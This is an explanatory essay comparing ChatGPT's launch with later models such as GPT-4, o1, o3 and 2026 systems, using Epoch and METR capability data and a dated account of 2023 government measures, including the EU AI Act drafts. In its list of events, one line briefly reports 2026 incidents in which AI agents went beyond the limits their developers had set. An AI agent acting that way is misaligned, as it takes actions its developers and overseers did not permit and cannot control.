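# Why ChatGPT's launch, and not later and larger capability gains, set off the AI policy surge of 2023

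## What does it mean to compare reactions to AI releases?

On 30 November 2022, the artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and instructions in ordinary written language. Over the following year, governments began to deal with AI regularly. US senators questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the White House issued an executive order on AI, and Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. The timing looks odd because the model ChatGPT ran on was already months old. OpenAI and its rivals have since released systems that improved far more on their predecessors than ChatGPT did, but governments are usually said to have taken less notice of them.

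Checking whether that account is right first requires some agreement about what counts as an improvement and what counts as a reaction.

### How ChatGPT came out and spread

Chatbots like ChatGPT run on a large language model, a neural network that learns which words tend to follow others from enormous amounts of text. OpenAI had had a powerful one, GPT-3, since 2020, but it was tricky to get it to produce exactly what a user wanted (Kahn, 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*). OpenAI addressed this by training the model further on human judgements. People wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI trained a scoring model on those rankings and adjusted the chatbot until its answers scored well.

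OpenAI had already used this method on InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling" of InstructGPT and reported only slight differences in how it had collected the data. It built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022, and VentureBeat's launch-day coverage treated the chatbot as another part of that series. The changes were mostly in how OpenAI presented the model and how people could use it. Users could ask follow-up questions or point out mistakes, and anyone with a web browser could try it for free, under the modest label of a "research preview".

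OpenAI's staff did not expect much of ChatGPT. Kahn reported that early testers were unsure what to talk to it about, and that the company turned for a while to specialist chatbots for professionals. It returned to ChatGPT only when those ran into trouble too. "None of us were that enamored by it," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison (2023) quotes an account of a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

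After that the figures conflict. The investment bank UBS put the number of users at 57 million by the end of December, according to ITIF (2023), a technology policy institute in Washington. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023), a Reuters report, cited a UBS estimate of 100 million monthly users in January, which made ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years. The 100 million figure for ChatGPT, which people still repeat, was estimated from website traffic. A news report on the Center for Genetics and Society's site pointed out that OpenAI had released no count of monthly users comparable to TikTok's.

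The New York Times reported a figure about a third of the UBS estimate. Two people with knowledge of the figures told the paper that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered this much more reliable, because Similarweb, the firm behind the UBS data, estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. OpenAI's own later counts, collected in *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, don't settle which figure is right, because they measure weekly users and start only in November 2023. They rose from 100 million that month to 400 million in February 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026.

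The dispute matters less than it might seem for a comparison of policy reactions, because thirty million people in two months is still a very fast spread for a product whose makers had bet on 100,000 in a week. Growth was not steady, though. The Hill's *ChatGPT drew billions of visits, prompted government AI action in first year* gives Similarweb's count of monthly visits, which peaked at 1.8 billion in May 2023, fell to 1.4 billion in August, perhaps because students were on holiday, and recovered to 1.7 billion in October.

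### The events to compare

The comparison covers five launches, or groups of launches, and one run of failures.

- ChatGPT (30 November 2022): a free chatbot on a GPT-3.5 model.
- GPT-4 (14 March 2023): OpenAI's next large model, which accepts images as well as text.
- o1 (12 September 2024): OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.
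- o3 (announced 20 December 2024, released 16 April 2025): the successor to o1, and OpenAI's first reasoning model with full use of tools such as web search.
- The first AI agents (from October 2024): systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using software tools, such as OpenAI's Operator, which works a web browser.
- The incidents of 2026: cases in which AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set.

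Some releases on the list are hard to date. OpenAI showed o3 to the public in December 2024 but at first opened it only to safety testers, according to Willison's notes on the announcement. The general release, which OpenAI (2025) presented as a "step change", came almost four months later. Anyone counting government reactions in the three months after o3 has to choose between those dates, and the choice changes the count. Agents have no single release date either. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, but Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, thought it looked very similar to a demonstration that Anthropic, a rival developer, had given the previous October.

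Reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 overlap the most. GPT-4 came out only fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so nearly everything governments did in 2023 came after both.

The systems also differed in who could use them at launch. ChatGPT was open to anyone. OpenAI sold GPT-4 to subscribers, though Microsoft also built it into its search engine, Bing. The first users of o1 paid for access and got 30 messages a week from the main version. Operator was available only to US subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan, at $200 a month, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). Because the systems differed in both how good they were and how many people used them, either could explain a weak reaction to o1.

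### Capability, salience and novelty

A capability gain is a new AI system's improvement on tests over the best earlier system. The most capable systems at a given time make up the frontier, so a capability gain moves the frontier forward. It doesn't depend on what the public had last seen. Measured against the frontier, ChatGPT was a step from one GPT-3.5 model to another. But before its release in 2022, almost no one had typed a sentence into a language model, so most people who tried it saw several years of progress at once.

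A large capability gain can also go almost unnoticed. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it wrote that in casual conversation the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle", a remark Fortune (2023) reported the same day. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth. The difference became clear only on harder tasks, and most people do not use a chatbot for anything like a bar exam. When OpenAI (2024) announced o1, it claimed "a new level of AI capability" for complex reasoning, but said in the same post that its existing model, GPT-4o, would be more capable for many common purposes for now.

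Salience is how much attention an issue gets from the public, the press and politicians at a given time. It is easy to confuse with use, and the two often rise together, as they did in early 2023. They can also diverge, since most of what people use every week is not in the news. ChatGPT has about twelve times as many weekly users as it had in November 2023, but this does not mean that people argue about it twelve times as much.

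An event's novelty is how different it seems to its audience from anything they have met before, so it depends on who is reacting. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, said in an interview that Willison quotes that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world". The model was no longer new to the people who knew it best, which may be why they predicted the public's response so badly. The public gets used to chatbots too, so a second one seems less novel than the first, even if it is much better.

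A response function is the part of a forecast that determines how much caution or regulation follows from a given input. Every forecast of the next ten years of AI has one, stated or not. The input could be capability, with governments doing more as systems improve. It could be salience, in which case capability matters only as far as people notice it. Or capability gains could make new products and new kinds of accidents possible, which would draw attention and lead to a policy response.

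These views imply different responses when a developer builds a system far beyond the frontier and keeps it in-house. If governments respond to capability, and know about the system, they act now. If they respond to salience, they do nothing. On the chain view, they do nothing until a product or an accident brings the system to public attention, and may then do a great deal at once.

### Four levels of policy response

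Policy response here means what governments do after an event. It does not include a website's rules for its own users, such as the ban on ChatGPT-written answers that the programmers' forum Stack Overflow introduced five days after the launch (Timelines Wiki, *ChatGPT Timeline (2018–2026)*). Government responses fall into four levels.

| Level | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Hearings, speeches, inquiries | In May 2023 Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the dangers of AI, as The Hill reported |
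| Proposals | Bills, draft rules, published plans | In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a law that would license developers of advanced AI |
| New institutions or voluntary commitments | Bodies without power to compel, and promises that companies can withdraw | In 2024 OpenAI agreed to give the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, two government testing bodies, early access to a research version of o1 |
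| Binding rules | Laws, orders and bans that someone must obey | In October 2023 a White House order required developers of models that pose serious risks to notify the government when training them, according to The Hill |

Which AI release drew the biggest reaction can depend on how we measure reaction. Suppose one release leads to forty hearings and no law, and another leads to three hearings and a statute. The first drew the bigger reaction if we count attention, and the second did if we count binding rules. Much of the disagreement about 2023 could come from this difference, with some people thinking of headlines and summits and others of what developers had to do differently.

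Timing also complicates the count. A committee can call a witness within weeks, while a law often takes years, so attention tends to cluster soon after the event that caused it, and binding rules arrive late, when something else is in the news. A recent event will always look weak at the top level because legislatures have not had time to act. An older event may be credited with laws that officials were drafting before it happened.

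The levels measure how far a government has committed itself, not how important the commitment is or how much good or harm it did. Italy's ban on ChatGPT was binding, but it was temporary and applied to a single product. A testing institute with no legal powers might well change more in the long run.

### The claim in three parts

People usually make three claims together: that ChatGPT was barely an advance, that the world reacted strongly to it, and that much bigger advances later drew little reaction. Each could be false while the other two are true.

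1. ChatGPT was a small capability gain over the models already on sale.
2. ChatGPT caused the largest policy surge, that is, the largest rise in policy responses above the earlier trend.
3. Later and larger capability gains caused weaker policy responses.

Test results can largely settle the claim about the size of the gain, provided they include the GPT-3.5 models that developers could already buy. But tests of knowledge and reasoning would mostly miss other kinds of improvement. OpenAI credited its training on human feedback with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful output, and a model that ordinary people can use without special skill is arguably better, even if its exam scores don't change.

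The claim that ChatGPT set off the 2023 policy surge is about both the size of the surge and its cause. Governments may well have done more in 2023 than after any other event on the list, but ChatGPT may not be the reason, since GPT-4 came out in March. The Hill plausibly tied congressional interest to the growing popularity of ChatGPT and its rivals, but Altman's testimony and the White House order also came after GPT-4. If GPT-4 caused most of the surge, there is little left to explain, because a large reaction would have followed a large capability gain, as one might expect.

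Reactions to later releases may look weaker partly because a surge is a rise above trend, and the trend had already risen. Once a government has an AI office and a committee that meets on AI every month, a new model can keep many officials busy without a visible jump in the count. This higher baseline could explain part of the apparent quiet after o1, but so could real indifference. Telling the two apart requires looking at what officials did with the news.

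All three claims are about what happened, which is all a forecaster needs. What governments should react to is a different question, and people constantly confuse the two, usually when they use the word "overreaction". If governments respond to salience and hardly at all to capability, someone who thinks this is foolish should still expect it to continue, unless there is some reason to expect a change. It is also not obviously foolish. Within weeks of the launch, as Hu noted, people were worried about cheating in schools and about misinformation, and those harms depend on how many people use a system at least as much as on how capable it is. A modest model with tens of millions of users can give a government more to deal with than a far more capable one that a few hundred researchers are testing. The opposing argument is that some dangers grow with capability whether or not the public is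 paying attention, and a government that waits for public attention will respond to those dangers late.

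## How large a capability gain was ChatGPT next to later systems?

The people who built ChatGPT called it a small technical step, though its popularity gave them reason to boast. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for MIT Technology Review that March, when the chatbot already had tens of millions of users. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that the raw capabilities of ChatGPT and its predecessors "don't actually differ substantially" on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that OpenAI had been selling access to the same basic models for almost a year.

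OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its safety decisions. Sandhini Agarwal told Heaven that the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already available and produced the same unwanted outputs that testers found in the chatbot.

OpenAI may have liked to call ChatGPT old technology because this made releasing a product with known faults look less rash. But its customers could check that GPT-3.5 models were on sale in 2022. The four also claimed only that scores on standard tests had barely changed, not that nothing had improved. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, thought that training the model on conversations had made a big difference, and Leike called the change in how people could use the model "amazing progress".

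Checking that claim, and comparing ChatGPT with what came later, takes a scale that covers models from both 2022 and 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can measure the gain from ChatGPT to much later systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 93% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, according to Epoch AI. But GPT-3.5 would score close to zero on a test hard enough to challenge o3.

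The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by stitching many benchmarks together. Each AI model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope, and the three numbers predict a score:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score climbs from there. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using every test result it has. GPT-3.5 and o3 may have hardly any tests in common, but GPT-4 shares some with each, and many such overlaps make it possible to place all the models on one scale. The current version uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, by Epoch AI's count.

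Only differences between scores carry meaning, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

Scores also change over time because Epoch AI refits them all as new results come in. In a 2026 version that Epoch AI used to study how long models stay in the lead, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the version of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead. The difference between two scores is therefore reliable only if both come from the same version.

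The standard index leaves out every model from before 2023 because too few test results exist for them. For an analysis in December 2025, Epoch AI relaxed that rule and included older models with as few as three benchmark scores. The table shows this extended version beside the standard one that Epoch AI used in September 2026, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Developer | Release | Extended version, December 2025 | Standard version, September 2026 |
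|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | January 2022 | 104.6 (80.0–111.7) | – |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | March 2022 | 118.6 (104.3–122.2) | – |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) | 130 (fixed) |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 135.2 (129.7–139.7) | 135.8 (132.2–139.3) |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
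| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | – | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | – | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |

### From GPT-3.5 to o3

The index has no separate score for the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2022, so its capability has to be estimated from related models. GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 in the extended version of the index, more than any other model from 2022, including PaLM (114.6), which Google had not released. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a November 2023 model from the same family, scores 117.2. The family's score was therefore about the same eight months before ChatGPT and a year after it, so the best estimate of ChatGPT's capability gain is close to zero.

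"Close to zero" is approximate. In the September 2026 version, the scores of three editions of GPT-3.5 Turbo range from 113.0 to 118.2, so a real change of a few points could easily be mistaken for noise.

The right baseline for ChatGPT is GPT-3.5, which had been on sale since March 2022. Measured from InstructGPT instead, the GPT-3.5 family is 14 points better, which would make ChatGPT look like a larger step than GPT-4. The two baselines are easy to confuse because Heaven describes InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5, while Epoch AI scores them as separate models and rates InstructGPT much lower.

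GPT-4 was a clear step up from GPT-3.5, scoring 7.2 points higher in the extended version of the index. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) claimed human-level performance on various professional and academic tests, though it said the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for as long.

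The biggest rise on the index came with the reasoning models. In June 2024 the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. By the middle of April 2025 it was o3, at 147.1 in the September 2026 version, which makes 17 points in ten months. It took four releases to get there:

- o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI launched on the same day as o1-preview and that scores slightly higher, added 6.6 points in September 2024.
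- The full o1 added 6.0 in December.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google DeepMind, added 2.0 at the end of March 2025.
- o3 added 2.4 in April.

OpenAI presented o3 as a "step change", but it was only a small improvement, 2.4 points, on the best model then on sale. Its interval overlaps with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out about two weeks earlier. The gain is 4.4 points if counted from o3's announcement in December 2024, when o1 was the best model available. That figure assumes that the o3 of December was as good as the one OpenAI released in April, which the index can't confirm.

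Either way, none of the four was a larger step than GPT-4. The fairest comparison uses only the extended version, where GPT-4 gained 7.2 points on the best earlier model and o1 gained 5.9. The 17 points accumulated over the whole ten months, so people following the news saw a series of moderate improvements from competing companies. Leads also became short. The second-longest on record, after GPT-4's, is o1's, at a little over three months.

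Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. At the slower pace, the frontier would have gained about 5 points in those ten months instead of 17, which suggests that most of the rise came from reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar pattern in three of the four measures it examined, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then progress two to three times as fast as before.

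The same report warns that "reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes made within a few months of each other, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power spent on each answer. In its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI placed the acceleration in April 2024, and even the 90% range ends in August, a few weeks before o1-preview came out. That range is seventeen months wide, so I would not rely on the date, but it is another reason to speak of a reasoning period rather than credit reasoning models with every point.

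The frontier gained another 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, the leading model on 1 September 2026.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a more tangible unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Then it has the AI model attempt the same tasks several times each and fits a curve to the results:

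chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with human working time in place of difficulty.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the model is usually several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

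METR has published two versions of its figures. The second, from January 2026, uses more tasks but leaves out GPT-3.5.

| Model | Release | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 11 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 38 minutes |
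| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | – | 11 hours 18 minutes |

The GPT-3.5 figure comes from a model that OpenAI released in September 2023, according to Epoch AI's published copy of METR's data, so it stands in for the GPT-3.5 available when ChatGPT launched. If anything, the later model should perform better than the earlier one.

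Compared with later gains, GPT-4's looks larger on METR's time horizons than on the ECI. In the first version of METR's figures, GPT-4's horizon was nine times that of GPT-3.5, while the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 was about fivefold. The ECI rose 7 points with GPT-4 and 17 over the later period. METR's second version puts the later rise at elevenfold but leaves out GPT-3.5, so it can't be used to compare the two gains.

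Results for early agents are similarly split. In October 2024, Anthropic demonstrated a model operating a computer and released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The updated model had a horizon of 30 minutes in the first version of METR's time-horizon estimates, longer than o1-preview's, but it scored about two points below o1-mini on the ECI. It was a modest advance by either measure, and six months later o3's horizon was three times as long.

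The newest figures are the least certain. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it gives only a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes the problem to the task set, which has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. Counting only the tasks METR has kept private lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.

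A model's estimated time horizon can fall even when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Errors of this size make it hard to rank the models of 2026, but they barely affect the comparison with GPT-3.5, because o3's horizon was already about 150 times as long as GPT-3.5's.

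### Disputes over the scores

The scarcity of data from before 2023 weakens this comparison. Epoch AI urges caution with scores from those years, and the uncertainty intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap so much that the true gap could be far from the estimated 7 points.

This matters less for ChatGPT than it seems to, because the estimate of zero gain rests mainly on ChatGPT coming from the same family as the models already on sale, which is true whatever that family's score. If ChatGPT had been 7 points better than its predecessors, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have had to lose those points within a year, which seems unlikely.

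The data for GPT-4 are better. The September 2026 version includes more test results from 2023, and in it GPT-4 scores 8 to 13 points higher than the various editions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't overlap. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 14 to 59 seconds, and the one for GPT-4 runs from about two and a half to ten minutes.

A deeper dispute is whether capability can be measured on a single scale. Epoch AI compares its Capabilities Index (ECI) to an IQ test, which is meant to measure a broad ability behind many specific skills. Scores on both depend on which tasks are included. Developers can train models for particular benchmarks, and a model that excels in one narrow field may get a low overall score.

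The size of the reasoning gain also depends on the tasks measured. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training by reward works well. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, models must write machine-learning code in only five attempts and without outside tools. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, although the comparison rests on only about a year of earlier data.

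There is no single objective measure of long-term improvement, as Epoch AI acknowledges. When Epoch launched its Capabilities Index (ECI), 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, GPT-4's 7-point gain should have multiplied the horizon by less than three, but METR's figures show that it grew ninefold.

ChatGPT's gain on standard benchmarks is small on any scale made from them, and the gains of GPT-4 and the reasoning period are much larger. Changing the scale can stretch or shrink a gap, but it can't create one between two models that perform the same on every test. The two measures give conflicting results on whether the reasoning period's gain was larger than GPT-4's. "Later and larger capability gains" is therefore a safe description of what followed ChatGPT, but a doubtful one of what followed GPT-4.

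Ease of use is the hardest objection to answer, because both measures leave it out by design. Epoch AI and METR estimate what a model can do in expert hands. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across different settings to capture the upper end of what it can do. METR tries out software set-ups on a small group of tasks before the real test and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability.

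ChatGPT mostly changed what people without prompting experience could do with a model. OpenAI's John Schulman told MIT Technology Review that it was better at inferring what people wanted, and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. A programmer who already knew how to get good answers from GPT-3.5 gained little from this, but someone who had never gotten anything useful out of a language model may have gained nearly everything GPT-3.5 could do.

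ChatGPT may have been the largest step of all in what an ordinary person could get done, even though the frontier had hardly moved. Neither the ECI nor METR's time horizons measure this kind of gain. An experiment could have measured it by giving the same everyday tasks to untrained people, half of them with ChatGPT and half with the GPT-3.5 models that developers were using. ChatGPT would likely have done very well, perhaps improving on its predecessor by more than any later release on the list did. GPT-4, for example, arrived in a chat window that people already knew how to use.

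## What did governments do in 2023, and was it ChatGPT or GPT-4 that moved them?

If governments respond to measured capability, we would expect them to have begun acting in mid-March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. In the fifteen weeks before that, they could react to ChatGPT, but it had barely advanced the frontier of AI capability. The table therefore gives the dates of the main government measures, along with the level of policy response each reached.

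| Month | Measure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | EU governments adopt a common position on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI | Proposals |
| January 2023 | Congressman Ted Lieu introduces a resolution on AI; state lawmakers file AI bills | Proposals |
| February | Parliament's negotiators propose to treat text from systems like ChatGPT as high-risk | Proposals |
| March | The same negotiators present duties for general-purpose AI | Proposals |
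| March | Italy restricts ChatGPT | Binding rules |
| April | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a world summit | Attention |
| May | Sam Altman testifies to a US Senate subcommittee | Attention |
| June | The European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act | Proposals |
| July | The White House announces companies' voluntary commitments | Voluntary commitments |
| September | Senators meet technology executives behind closed doors | Attention |
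| October | President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Binding rules |
| November | Britain hosts the Bletchley summit; Britain and the US announce AI safety institutes | New institutions |
| December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Proposals (law from 2024) |

### Bills, a ban and promises

US state legislatures were among the first to react. By 24 March 2023, lawmakers in at least 28 states had introduced bills or resolutions on AI, according to LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers’ Attention to AI* (2023). The figure for all of 2022 was at least 17. The two counts come from different trackers, and the 2022 count covers only general AI bills, so the real rise may have been smaller than it looks.

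Most of the 2023 bills would have set up a task force, a commission or an agency. Others dealt with faked sexual images or political advertising, which had worried lawmakers before ChatGPT came out. Only one bill in the country mentioned ChatGPT by name, a Massachusetts proposal that would have required companies to disclose how they designed such models, assess the risks regularly and watermark the text. Only Georgia had enacted anything by then, including funding for an AI manufacturing project.

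Congress did less. In late January Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, wrote in The New York Times that he was "freaked out" by unregulated AI. A few days later he introduced a resolution on AI that he had asked ChatGPT to write. It never left committee. Jay Obernolte, another congressman with a computer science degree, said that most of his colleagues "do not even know what AI is".

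Italy went much further. On 30 March its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Liguori and Foco (2023) explain that the Garante opened the case after months of heavy media coverage and a leak of users' personal data and chat queries, and they list OpenAI's failure to provide a privacy notice among its findings. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) adds the findings that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information and that nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI meant the service for people over 13. In April, the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions by the end of the month (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI did enough to restore the service on 28 April.

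Interest in AI grew quickly in Washington through the spring. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given tutorials there for years, usually to a few congressional aides. After ChatGPT took off, lawmakers and aides packed the room, according to a December 2023 feature in Deccan Herald. In May more than 50 lawmakers attended a dinner with Altman, who met over 100 members of Congress in the first half of the year.

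The voluntary commitments also began in May, after a White House meeting with the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters that officials had asked the companies to write their own safety rules, and that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had sent Microsoft's draft back with a request for more promises. The commitments the White House announced in July included letting outsiders test the companies' systems, which most of the companies already did. The commitments required little of the companies, and no one could enforce them.

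Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, was the strongest US measure of the year. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Biden could impose this without Congress, which had held many meetings on AI but still had not passed any AI legislation by December.

Two days later, representatives of 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England. They signed a 12-paragraph statement about AI's "transformative" potential and the "catastrophic" risk of misuse, and agreed to meet again. Around the same time, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, with staff but no power to keep a model off the market.

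Other plans fell through within months. In May Margrethe Vestager, the EU's head of digital policy, said Europe and the United States would publish a joint code of conduct "within weeks", but they did not. The G7 countries released their own voluntary code in October. The reaction also extended beyond the West, with China's rules on generative AI taking effect in August.

The policy surge of 2023 therefore consisted mostly of attention, proposals and promises. Of the Western measures in the table, only the Italian order and Biden's order imposed binding requirements before the end of the year.

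### How ChatGPT changed the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the best case for separating what ChatGPT caused from what would have happened anyway, because it has dated drafts from before and after the launch. The European Commission first proposes an EU law. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament then each adopt their own version and negotiate a common text.

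The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use. Systems for hiring or policing counted as high-risk and had to meet strict requirements, while chatbots mostly needed only what the Commission called "minimum transparency obligations". The scheme had no obvious place for a model with many uses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission, sent back 20 pages of comments on the draft. He said in the Deccan Herald feature that anything not on the list of high-risk uses would not count, and that the list left out most AI systems.

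People usually say that ChatGPT surprised European policymakers, or "blindsided" them, in the same feature's words, but the Council had already acted. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, argue that ChatGPT's release led to significant changes in the draft law in less than a year, to deal with a technology that most European regulators had not seen as high-risk. That is a fair description of the Commission's proposal and what became of it.

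An early Council draft had kept general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone put it to a regulated use. On 13 May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council's meetings, replaced that clause with a new section (Council of the EU, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil*, 2022). The new section defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as "question answering" and translation.

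If anyone might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and make the system accurate and secure. The provider would also have to give other companies the information they needed to build lawful products on it. Small companies would be exempt. A larger company could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

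The Council then softened this. A draft from the Council of the EU (2022) shows that by September 2022 negotiators were adapting the requirements to general-purpose systems. The final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), no longer applied the requirements directly. The Commission would decide how to apply them, up to 18 months after the law came into force. The final version kept the exemption for providers that excluded high-risk uses.

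National ambassadors approved that text unanimously on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after the launch, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). ChatGPT had nothing to do with this measure, though anyone who counted measures by their official date would attribute it to the launch.

Parliament's plans were less settled. Its lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Tudorache had argued before ChatGPT's release that the law must cover the new models, according to the Deccan Herald feature. Yet early in 2023, as Wolff and colleagues point out, he told Reuters that generative AI was "another discussion" that he did not expect to have in this law.

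In February the two negotiators changed course and proposed classifying AI-written text as high-risk if readers could mistake it for human work (IAPP's *EU Parliament considers compromise amendments to AI Act* names ChatGPT as the example). Other policymakers replied that systems that merely generate text were "not risky at all", and the proposal was not adopted.

The plan that did survive appeared on 14 March, and Meyer described it the next day in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (2023). Providers of general-purpose AI would have to check the training data for bias, document any risks they could not remove, and let outsiders audit the AI's performance, predictability and safety. Parliament adopted a version of it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023).

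The June text introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The provider of such a model would have duties regardless of how the model was later used. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Many of the duties resembled those for high-risk systems, but Parliament insisted that it was not classing foundation models as high-risk. Wolff and colleagues found the distinction perplexing, and it looks like a compromise between people who wanted the February proposal and people who had rejected it.

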